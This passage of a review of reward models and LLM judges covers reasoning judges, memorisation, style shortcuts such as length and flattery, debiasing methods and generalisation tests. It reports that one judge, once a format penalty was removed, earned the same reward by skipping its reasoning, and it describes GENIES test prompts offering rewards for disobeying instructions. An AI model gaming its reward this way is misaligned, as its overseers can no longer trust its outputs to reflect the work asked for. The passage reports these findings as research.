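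Chen and colleagues gave a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 9,000 preference pairs with their labels and had it write reasoning to justify each label. They trained the judge to imitate this reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to train it on a larger set of general, coding and maths pairs. They also trained the same starting model, apparently Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to output only verdicts.

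| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Reasoning examples, 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Reasoning examples, then verdicts only on all pairs | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning on all pairs | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

When both were trained on the full set of pairs, the reasoning model scored higher than the verdict-only model by 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB, which covers 49 kinds of real-world request. Going from 9,000 pairs to the full set raised the verdict-only model's score by 2.1 points on RewardBench but lowered it by a point on RMB. The reasoning model improved on all three benchmarks, so what it learned from the extra labels seems to have transferred more widely.

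The model in the fourth row had seen the same reasoning examples but then learned to answer directly, and it did no better than the verdict-only model on RMB. Either the judge has to write out its reasoning to benefit from it, or the later training on verdicts erased what the model had learned from the examples.

This is the best evidence here that trained reasoning helps, but the comparison isn't completely equal. The reasoning judge learned from text written by much stronger models, and that text may have contained knowledge that the labels did not. It also used far more computation for each verdict. The verdict-only model was also generative, so the experiment leaves open how a scalar model would have done. RMB's overall score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, and the comparison doesn't show which improved.

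Most of the gain on RewardBench did not depend on the stronger models' examples. Reinforcement learning alone raised the 32B model's score from 85.8 to 89.5. Adding instructions to write criteria or solve the problem first raised it to 90.8, and adding the examples raised it to 91.4. But the model trained to give only verdicts scored 90.9, so without the examples, reasoning had no advantage on this benchmark. On ordinary chat, the reasoning judge scored slightly lower than the untrained model (95.3 against 95.8).

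These examples explained a known label, like the ones that hurt Mahan and colleagues' judge, but they helped even before any reinforcement learning. The larger base model, the quality of the explanations and the small number of examples could all have contributed. Chen and colleagues say they added reinforcement learning because imitation often overfits to patterns in the examples.

The RM-R1 paper illustrates the benefit with two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the examples preferred the longer list for being comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight, 40%, and chose the other list, in line with the label. One of its reasons was that vision loss is not typical of the disease. That reason is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, but a better reason would not have changed the reward.

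When training starts from a model that already reasons well, the resulting judge does relatively better on maths. Chen and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, this version scored higher on RM-Bench than the one in the table (83.9 against 79.1) but lower on RMB (69.8 against 73.0). At 7 billion, it scored 2.2 points higher on RM-Bench and 11.3 points lower on RMB. A small model that has learned to solve problems may have lost some of its ability to judge ordinary requests.

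### A small reasoning model against a large scalar one

*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge, Branch-and-Rethink, that reads each pair of answers twice. In the first pass, it chooses up to three criteria that matter most for the question, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers in light of those problems and gives a verdict. The 14-billion-parameter version scores lower than INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter scalar model, on RewardBench but much higher on RM-Bench.

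| Benchmark | INF-ORM, 70B scalar | Branch-and-Rethink, 14B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 92.1 |
| RM-Bench, average | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| RM-Bench, maths | 65.6 | 92.6 |
| RM-Bench, code | 56.8 | 79.8 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 66.3 | 77.3 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 94.8 | 93.7 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 74.7 |

More than four-fifths of the reasoning model's 15-point lead on RM-Bench comes from maths and code, and the model has no advantage on safety. Its lead on RMB comes mostly from harmlessness, and the two models are within two points on helpfulness. The scalar model leads on RewardBench mainly because of hard chat, where it scores 91.0 against the reasoning model's 82.4.

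INF-ORM and Branch-and-Rethink differed in base model, training data and computation. INF-ORM uses Llama 3.1, while Branch-and-Rethink uses Qwen3, a newer family of models that had already learned to reason at length. Branch-and-Rethink's training data included 18,000 pairs about maths and code, and Jiao and colleagues don't describe INF-ORM's data. On the same hardware, INF-ORM took 0.25 seconds per case and Branch-and-Rethink took 15.9, about 64 times as long. Jiao and colleagues did not train a scalar model on Qwen3-14B with the same pairs, which would have been the most useful comparison.

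Their other experiments suggest where the accuracy came from. Averaged over the three benchmarks, Branch-and-Rethink scored 84.2, compared with 77.8 for the RM-R1 model of the same size built on Qwen2.5. Merging the two passes into one lowered the score by only 0.9 points, and leaving out HelpSteer3, the one dataset that Chen and colleagues hadn't used, lowered it by 2.1. If these effects add up, they account for about half of the 6.4-point difference, and the newer base model is the most obvious explanation for the rest.

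Removing the maths pairs from the training data lowered the judge's RM-Bench score by only 0.9 points, and removing the code pairs lowered it by 0.5, although its lead over the scalar model is largest in maths and code. The other datasets probably contain some maths and code too, but the small losses suggest that most of the judge's skill in these areas came from Qwen3. Removing HelpSteer3 lowered its RMB score by 4.4 points, and removing the Skywork pairs lowered it by 5.0. These two datasets cover general requests and safety. The judge seems to have depended on labels much more for matters of preference and policy than for checking solutions.

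Jiao and colleagues trained versions of the judge that reread the answers a third and a fourth time, and accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. They suspect that the judge began to flag errors that weren't there.

Reasoning time matters most when a developer needs many verdicts. At the measured speeds, judging 100,000 cases one after another would take about 7 hours with INF-ORM and 18 days with Branch-and-Rethink. Running many cases in parallel shortens both, and Jiao and colleagues argue that training can continue while the judge works. Still, a developer who mainly needs safety verdicts would spend the extra time for no gain on RM-Bench's safety pairs.

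It is also unclear how much of the written reasoning the judge needs. Training normally penalizes Branch-and-Rethink heavily for departing from the required format. When Jiao and colleagues removed the penalty, the judge learned to get the same reward by skipping the reasoning steps and writing very little before its verdict. They don't report how often it did so, but the 14B model's average score fell only from 84.2 to 83.3.

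## What do reward models memorise, and which shortcuts do they learn?

A reward model may rank a preference pair correctly because it learned something that applies to other pairs, or because it saw that pair in training. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated these two explanations by training the same model many times and leaving out different people's labels each time.

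### Counterfactual memorisation

For each pair, they took the average probability that the models gave to the labelled choice when the pair was in their training data, and subtracted the average when it wasn't:

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}}) \mid \text{in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}}) \mid \text{held out}\big]$$

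Suppose models trained on a pair give its label a probability of 0.95, and models trained without it give the label 0.40. The pair's counterfactual memorisation is the difference, 0.55, and models that haven't seen the pair usually rank its answers wrongly. A pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 has a memorisation of only 0.05, because models can rank its answers almost as well from what they learned elsewhere.

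For each of two datasets, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets. Each pair was used to train 20 models and held out from the other five. They held out all of a person's pairs together, so that those five models could not learn the person's tastes from other conversations. The first dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people in 38 countries, who chatted with 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. The second, Community, supplied 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four answers, all written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

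The reward models ranked most pairs correctly even when they hadn't trained on them, and few pairs were highly memorised. Most of what the models got right therefore also applied to new labellers, though it could include habits the labellers shared.

To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, the researchers measured 84 features of each answer, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it refused the request. They added the datasets' information about the people and the models, then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's results from these features.

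| Share of variance explained | PRISM | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when the pair was in training | 56% | 63% |
| Probability when the pair was held out | 52% | 38% |
| Memorisation (the difference) | 39% | 33% |

Most of the variation in memorisation remains unexplained. Some of it is probably noise, since each held-out probability is an average over only five models.

The researchers then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features behind it, to estimate how much each group of features mattered. These are the average sizes of the effects on PRISM:

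| Difference between the two answers | When the pair was in training | When it was held out |
|---|---|---|
| Which language model wrote them | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| How strongly the person preferred one | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 |

### Easy pairs

Models that had trained on a pair found it much easier to rank when the preference was strong, but the strength of the preference made little difference to other models except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. They argue that a good reward model would use general rules to recognise obvious cases and use its capacity to memorise for close or controversial ones.

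The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss doesn't obviously produce this pattern, since it pushes hardest on the pairs that a model gets wrong. But for PRISM, the researchers added a margin term from Meta's Llama 2, which requires a larger score gap when the person's preference was stronger. When the gap is already 3, the ordinary loss pushes the scores apart with a strength of only 0.05, compared with 0.12 when the margin is at its maximum of 1. Meta's team reported that the term helps when one answer is clearly better and hurts when the two are similar, so this choice of loss may account for part of the PRISM result.

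Community had no margin term and showed the same pattern, but the researchers had to estimate preference strength there from cases where several people judged the same answers. When those people disagree, a model that gives each answer a single score can't match all their labels, however much it memorises. That alone would make agreement look like a cause of memorisation, which weakens the evidence for this finding.

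### Who wrote the answer, and who labelled it

The reward models' inputs didn't identify the language model that wrote each answer, but each language model has a recognisable style. The reward models' average scores ranked the 21 language models in PRISM in nearly the same order as people's ratings (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85). When an unpopular model's answer won, the reward models did much worse on pairs they hadn't trained on, but only moderately worse on pairs from their training data. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associate a language model's style with quality and memorise the exceptions.

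This habit would fail on answers from a new model that imitates a popular model's style. But popular models are presumably popular partly because they answer better, so even a reward model that evaluated answers perfectly would score them higher on average. Comparisons where people preferred the less popular model's answer are better evidence, although some of those labels will be careless.

In Community, memorisation was high for people with at most a secondary education. These people didn't differ from the others in their English or in the topics they raised, but nearly all of them joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the reward models had detected the wave from people's prompts and preferences. Education and recruitment wave overlap so much that the data can hardly separate them. A simpler possibility is that this group's choices were less predictable.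 Held-out accuracy would then be low for them, but long training could still fit their labels, so their memorisation would be high even if the models couldn't identify the group.

### Length, compliance and the exceptions

Length and complexity mattered more than twice as much for held-out pairs as for training pairs in PRISM, and about twice as much in Community. The models predicted that longer and more complex answers would win, and could fit pairs where the shorter answer won only by memorising them. In PRISM, the most memorised pairs typically had a brief chosen answer, sometimes a single word.

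Similarly, the models readily preferred answers that did what the user asked, and memorised the cases where people preferred a refusal. They also had to memorise most of the cases where people preferred an answer in a language other than English. Flattery and agreement with the user had little effect overall. Contrary to the usual expectation, though, the models did worse on held-out pairs when only the chosen answer had accepted the user's framing without question.

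All these results come from reward models built on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model by current standards. The researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with the 3-billion-parameter version, using fewer training runs. Memorisation was slightly higher, performance on unseen pairs hardly improved, and the same features mattered. The researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

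Verhoeven and colleagues trained small adapters, amounting to 2% of the model's weights, which earlier research suggests produces less memorisation than training the whole model. But they made three passes through the data, although validation accuracy was highest after one (65% against 63% on PRISM, and 72% against 69% on Community). A developer who stopped after one pass should see less memorisation. They also found only associations between features and memorisation. To show that a feature causes memorisation, researchers would have to change that feature and train again.

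### Why the loss favours shortcuts

Some features that predict labels are easier to learn than others. The two answers differ in length in almost every pair, so thousands of pairs push the model's weights in the same direction. Factual errors vary from pair to pair, so learning to detect one helps the model little with the next.

A shortcut can lead a model to memorise the exceptions to it. Suppose the longer answer won in 70% of pairs, and length is the only general pattern that the model can detect. The best fit adds 0.85 to the longer answer's score, which gives the label a probability of 0.7 in ordinary pairs and 0.3 in exceptions, where the shorter answer won. The loss gradient is then more than twice as large on an exception as on an ordinary pair. No general rule would correct the exceptions, so the model can lower their loss only by memorising them. If long training raises every probability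 to 0.95, memorisation is 0.25 for ordinary pairs and 0.65 for exceptions. The label still gets a probability of only 0.3 in new exceptions.

The same thing would happen to a model with a good rule for evaluating answers. If 30% of the labels were wrong, those labels would be the exceptions, and the model would memorise them. High memorisation therefore identifies pairs that contradict a model's general rule, but not whether the rule or the label is wrong. To find that out, researchers have to change one feature of an answer and ask people what they think of the result.

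### Shortcuts measured against human preferences

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions per feature and used a language model to rewrite each answer with more of the feature. A second rewrite removed the feature again. They compared the two rewritten versions so any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice was the standard.

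The four reward models in the study had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same Skywork preference data. The study also included three prompted judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, a model disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

How often the models' preferences conflicted with people's varied greatly between features. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases, but people mostly liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them only about 15% of the time. The preference for longer versions was much weaker (60.1%), yet it conflicted with people's choices more often. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs, so they agreed no more often than chance. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was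 about 50% of the time, while the prompted judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of this to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, which seems too small an imbalance to explain such strong disagreement with people.

It may still be enough, however, because the test compares versions that differ only in jargon. In the Bradley-Terry model, a bonus of 0.18 for jargon reproduces a preference of 54.4%. Real differences in quality would usually outweigh a bonus that small in ordinary pairs, but nothing outweighs it in this test, so the version with jargon always scores higher. The test can therefore reveal a preference that people don't share, but not how often that preference would override a real difference in quality.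 RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the correct answer has the plainer style, are a better test of that.

Correlations between length and score are easy to measure but hard to interpret, because longer answers may score higher for being more complete. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 on RewardBench 2 for a reward model from Ai2 and 0.27 for one from Skywork, both built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the correlation was 0.31. The model chose the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, against 20% by chance, and its chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the main factor, which seems right, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores.

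*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures other surface features in the same way, counting paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question. The list could go on indefinitely, which is a problem for any fix that needs the shortcuts listed in advance.

### Penalising named shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, correct for several shortcuts at once. Their method is also called PRISM but has nothing to do with the dataset. It works as follows:

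1. A program measures each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as flattery from 0 to 10.
2. For each preference pair, the program calculates how similar the two answers are on these features. The similarity *K* is 1 when they match exactly and approaches 0 as they differ.
3. Training subtracts a multiple of *K* from the score gap, so that pairs with similar surface features need a larger gap to reach the same loss.
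4. Training also adds a penalty *R*, the sum of the squared correlations between the scores and each feature across a batch of answers.

The complete loss for a batch is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta - \lambda_1 K)\big] + \lambda_2 R$$

Δ is the ordinary score gap. The third step makes training concentrate more on pairs where surface features can't explain the label, but only slightly, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. For a pair with a score gap of 0.8 and identical surface features, the size of the gradient on the scores rises from 0.31 to 0.33. The penalty in the fourth step acts on the shortcuts more directly.

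Ye and colleagues trained a reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on about 800,000 pairs and tested it on two benchmarks outside its training data. It scored 87.8 on RewardBench. They report 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model built on the same size of Llama, but its four section scores average 84.7, so the gain is probably about 3 points. Most of the gain came from the reasoning section, where the score rose from 86.4 to 93.1. The best earlier method for reducing shortcuts in their comparison scored 87.0 overall.

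Ye and colleagues report correlations near zero between their corrected model's scores and length, tone and flattery, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's scores correlated strongly with length. On RM-Bench, however, their model scored 90.6% when the right answer had the more elaborate style and 46.9% when it had the plainer one. That 44-point gap is slightly larger than the 42-point gap for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had no such correction.

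Both results can be true because the penalty applies to a batch of answers to different prompts. A model's scores can have no overall correlation with length while the model still prefers the longer of two answers to the same prompt. The researchers also don't describe measuring markdown formatting.

Another weakness is that the method counts GPT-4o's rating of each answer's helpfulness among the shortcuts, although helpfulness is much of what a reward model is supposed to detect. The paper gives no error bars, so small differences such as the 0.8-point lead on RewardBench could be due to chance.

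### Giving less weight to fragile pairs

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) look for signs of a shortcut in how the reward model behaves during training. Before training starts, a program uses simple rules to create up to four plainer versions of each chosen answer, or up to six for code. It removes headings and bullet points, cuts repetition, and replaces confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. It discards versions that lose too many of the original words and, in maths and code, any that lose a number.

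During training, the current model scores the original and the plainer versions against the same rejected answer. Its sensitivity *s* to the edits is the average change in the score gap, plus a penalty for the share of edits that make the rejected answer win. The pair's weight in the loss is then:

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

Suppose the chosen answer leads by 0.8, and two plainer versions have leads of 0.5 and −0.1. The lead falls by 0.3 and 0.9, an average of 0.6. One of the two edits reversed the preference, so with a penalty of 0.2 for reversals, *s* is 0.7 and the weight is 0.3. If the lead had stayed near 0.8 in both versions, the pair would have kept almost its full weight.

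The researchers trained models on the HelpSteer3 preference pairs, with and without this reweighting.

| Reward model | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Bradley-Terry | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bradley-Terry | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
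| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

Here scores improved where a correction for shortcuts should improve them. They hardly changed when style favoured the right answer, but rose by 8.7 and 4.6 points when it favoured the wrong one. The smaller model also gained nearly 4 points when the styles matched, which suggests that it became better at detecting errors in content. But scores are still 36 to 41 points higher on easy pairs than on hard ones.

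The larger model gained less on every benchmark. On RewardBench 2 its safety score rose by 2.9 points and its overall score by 0.1, so its scores in other categories must have fallen slightly. The larger model also relied less on style before any correction, which matches what Wang and colleagues found for WorldPM. The method may therefore do little for reward models much larger than these.

All these benchmarks contain unfamiliar pairs. Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, and Ye and colleagues don't report it on held-out pairs from their own training mixture. We would expect smaller gains on held-out pairs, or even losses, because a shortcut learned from one source usually helps predict other labels from that source.

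When the researchers calculated the weights once, before training, the 4B model averaged 66.4 on RM-Bench, below the 69.0 it reached with no reweighting. Recalculating them throughout training raised the average to 73.1. Weights calculated before training can't identify which pairs will teach the model a shortcut, because it hasn't learned the shortcut yet.

The method reduced training speed by around a tenth because it had to score the extra versions. An edit may remove something useful along with the decoration, and the program never edits the rejected answer. The sensitivity also depends on the scale of the scores. If a model doubled all its scores, its choices would stay the same, but its score changes would double and the method would give many pairs less weight.

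A more direct approach is to train on the edited answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature was always rejected. Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench performance stayed about the same. The test pairs were made the same way as the new training pairs, so the gain was measured on familiar data. When Liu and colleagues used their plainer versions as extra preference pairs, the 4B model's RM-Bench average fell from 73.1 to between 71.8 and 72.6. Always marking the elaborate version as worse can also teach the opposite mistake. For lists, it would contradict what most people chose in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study.

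### When is a shortcut a fair cue?

People often prefer longer answers for good reasons, such as a step or a useful warning that the shorter answer leaves out. A reward model that can't check every detail may therefore be right to use length as evidence of quality.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) accepts that these features usually carry some information about quality. It cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two methods reduced the correlation between scores and length. Both methods also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. Overcorrection also seems to happen in practice, since *One Bias After Another* found it among Skywork's Qwen-based reward models, which had been trained to avoid length bias.

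A cue such as length becomes a shortcut when the model keeps relying on it after better evidence is available. Suppose the longer of two answers includes a step that the shorter one omits, and the model's score already reflects this. Adding the usual bonus for length then counts the same advantage twice. If the model has detected that the extra text is repetition, the bonus is unjustified. A correlation between scores and length can't distinguish these cases from legitimate use of length as a cue.

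Editing answers is one way to distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature. If a rewrite adds only padding and people's preferences don't change, a reward model that scores it higher is relying on a shortcut. If people like the change, as they did with lists, the feature may have value in itself. But people who judge quickly can have the same weakness as the model, so it would be more reliable to use labellers who have time to check the answers, or questions with known solutions.

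Rewritten answers can also be unnatural, so it helps to test models on real ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test called Arena-StyleConflict from human votes between chatbots' answers. In each pair, the person clearly preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A model that always scores the longer answer higher will get every pair wrong, while one that uses length only when it lacks better evidence should do reasonably well.

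Selecting pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer also selects for mistaken votes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs and 80% of votes are right. The shorter answer then wins 44% of votes, and about 27% of those votes are mistaken. A perfect evaluator would score only about 73% on the selected pairs, while a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. As with RM-Bench's hard pairs, a high score is therefore good evidence of evaluation only if the model also does well on a matching set in which people preferred the longer answer.

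## How well do they judge outside their training distribution?

Reward models and judge models usually work outside their training distribution, if only because new chatbots keep appearing after developers have collected the training pairs. The prompts, the model writing the answers, and the people supplying the labels can all change. The judging task can also change, for example from comparing two answers to scoring one, and the problems can get harder.

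Few tests change only one factor at a time. Ouyang and colleagues came close when they held out a group of labellers, and accuracy fell by less than three points. Accuracy fell by 20 points or more on RewardBench 2, which combined new prompts with new answering models and a harder format. A fall in accuracy on harder problems is also ambiguous because the base model may be unable to judge them, whatever labels it learned from.

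### Four judges on each other's tests

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested each of four fine-tuned judges from 2023 on the others' test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare pairs of answers, Prometheus to score single answers, and Auto-J to do both.

| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs (accuracy, %) | PandaLM's pairs (accuracy, %) | Prometheus's scores (correlation) |
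|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2 | 75.8 | 0.74 |

The judges lost the most accuracy when the task changed. JudgeLM was nearly as accurate on PandaLM's pairs as PandaLM itself, although the prompts, answering models and labellers all differed from those in JudgeLM's training data. Prometheus did very badly when it had to compare two answers, but when the researchers had it score each answer separately and compared the scores, its accuracy on JudgeLM's pairs rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. About half of its deficit against GPT-4 therefore arose because it failed to give verdicts in an unfamiliar form. GPT-4's lead on JudgeLM's pairs is hard to interpret, because GPT-4 had supplied the labels.

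The judges also did worse than GPT-4 on other tasks. On conversations with several turns, they scored 49 to 55%, while GPT-4 scored 67%. On one of the adversarial sets in LLMBar, a benchmark in which some wrong answers look better than the right ones, the judges scored 17 to 23%, compared with 64% for GPT-4. Scores that far below 50% are expected if the judges fit preference labels using a shortcut that favours the worse answer on this set.

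Huang and colleagues also found signs that the judges no longer followed instructions. When asked to reason before the verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format and wrote no reasoning. Telling Auto-J and Prometheus to look for factual errors or toxic content gave about the same accuracy as their original prompts. In one exception, which the paper doesn't discuss, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy on a safety test from 72% to 87%, so that judge could still make some use of new instructions.

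### Is a fine-tuned judge just a classifier?

The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning on one task with one prompt format turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, overfitted to its training data. To support this, the researchers trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA, trained to write its verdicts. The second was the same model with a new output layer that gave only a class or a score. The third was a classifier built on DeBERTa, which is about 20 times smaller than Vicuna-7B and doesn't generate text.

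The three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, and 72.4%, 70.9% and 72.3% on PandaLM's. DeBERTa was much worse only on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the items were too long for it. The larger model's extra knowledge therefore made almost no difference to scores on these familiar pairs.

The models' individual scores are better evidence than their equal accuracy that they had learned the same thing. On Prometheus's test, the scores from the writing version of Vicuna and the DeBERTa classifier each had a correlation of about 0.83 with the labels. If the models' errors were unrelated, their scores would have a correlation with each other of about 0.83 × 0.83, or 0.69. The actual correlation was 0.95, so two very different base models were making nearly the same errors.

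The three trained models seem to have shared something specific to this dataset beyond the labels. Noisy labels alone could make them agree with each other more than with the labels, as two perfect evaluators would, but then GPT-4 should also have agreed with them more than unrelated errors would predict. GPT-4's correlation with the labels was 0.74. With unrelated errors, its correlation with the trained models would be 0.61 to 0.63, and it was 0.62 to 0.63. This is good evidence of fitting in small judges from 2023 that had each learned from a single source.

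Such a judge can still be useful if its output shows when a case is unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues measured how widely JudgeLM spread its probability over possible next tokens, subtracted the same measure for its base model, and sent the half of cases with lower confidence to GPT-4. Across four test sets, JudgeLM alone averaged 69.7% and GPT-4 alone 78.9%. Sending the less confident half to GPT-4 gave 77.5%, compared with about 74.3% expected from sending a random half.

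### Later judges

By 2025 developers were training judges on much more varied data. For *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) combined public collections of judgments and preference pairs, and rewrote many of the judging prompts in different formats. They added judgments of answers to knowledge and maths questions, pairs of answers in contrasting styles, and general instruction data unrelated to judging. The table compares their judge with its base model and with RISE, a judge built on the same family of base models. IFEval tests instruction following, not judging.

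| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | JudgerBenchV2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 79.7 | 23.2 | 69.0 | 57.1 | 73.2 |
| RISE 7B | 88.2 | 40.5 | 72.6 | 46.1 | 44.2 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B | 91.0 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 60.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, prompted | 85.6 | 59.8 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 79.9 |
| RISE 32B | 92.7 | 63.9 | 73.7 | 56.4 | 62.9 |
| CompassJudger-2 32B | 92.6 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 62.2 | 79.5 |

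RISE still partly fits the 2024 description. It gained on RewardBench and JudgeBench, but lost 7 to 11 points on JudgerBenchV2 and far more on instruction following. CompassJudger-2 avoided nearly all of those losses, so training a judge does not necessarily cause them.

At 32 billion parameters, however, CompassJudger-2 beat its untrained base model on only two of the four judging benchmarks and did slightly worse on the other two. Its gain on JudgeBench may be partly due to familiar questions, because JudgeBench takes some of its questions from MMLU-Pro, and the training data include models' answers to a test for which the paper cites MMLU-Pro. JudgerBenchV2, the researchers' own benchmark, measures agreement with the majority opinion of three large language models, which serves as its answer key.

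Zhang and colleagues also changed the prompt, telling the judges that users prefer more detail when both answers are correct and complete. The score of RISE's 32B version fell 10.7% on RewardBench's hard chat section, where extra detail shouldn't matter because one answer usually misses the point. CompassJudger-2's score changed less, which the researchers count as robustness. But the 2024 study had treated an unchanged result after a changed prompt as a sign that judges were ignoring instructions. To tell the two apart, a test needs cases where the new instruction should reverse the verdict. CompassJudger-2's IFEval scores make it more plausible that the model is robust.

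Besides varied data, another remedy is to train the judge's reasoning with reinforcement learning. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained the judge in *Think-J* this way, using about 9,800 examples.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Auto-J's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-33B | 66.6 | 49.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, prompted | 86.5 | 68.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), prompted | 86.7 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
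| First CompassJudger, 32B | 83.8 | 69.4 | 80.7 |
| Think-J, 32B | 90.5 | 79.8 | 75.8 |

Think-J beat the first CompassJudger on two of the three tests, although CompassJudger had about 200 times as many training examples. Think-J also beat its own base model on all three, which would be unlikely if it had only fitted its training pairs. So the claim that fine-tuned judges are task-specific classifiers doesn't hold in general. JudgeLM is still a good example of such a classifier, since it scored no better than guessing on RM-Bench. The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative because developers can now prompt much stronger models.

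### When the labels fit several rules

Training pairs can teach the wrong rule even when every label is right. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 69 shifts in eight categories. In each shift, a reward model learned from one set of pairs and then judged another. In six categories, the two sets differ greatly in subject, language, context, difficulty, answer quality, or how closely the task resembles ordinary text. Only the other two categories make following the instruction conflict with something that usually goes along with it, such as being helpful or writing as a person would.

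Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B, a Meta model that had only been pretrained, with a linear head and about 650 training examples. The model did well on distribution shifts without traps. After training only on Python programming, it judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy (an appendix gives 90%). After training on easy visual puzzles, it judged much harder ones with 75% accuracy.

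Results varied widely between the traps. One set of prompts offers a reward for disobeying an instruction. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but offers $100 for an answer in capitals. The reward model should prefer the lowercase answer. A reward model trained on maths chose correctly in 45.6% of such cases.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Choosing the more probable answer | Trained on the test's own kind of pair |
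|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6 | 48.3 | 91.9 |
| Programming | Requests for wrong answers | 42.4 | 18.4 | 95.2 |
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12.4 | 13.8 | 100.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2 | 36.8 | 100.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Sycophancy | 94.4 | 51.6 | 96.8 |

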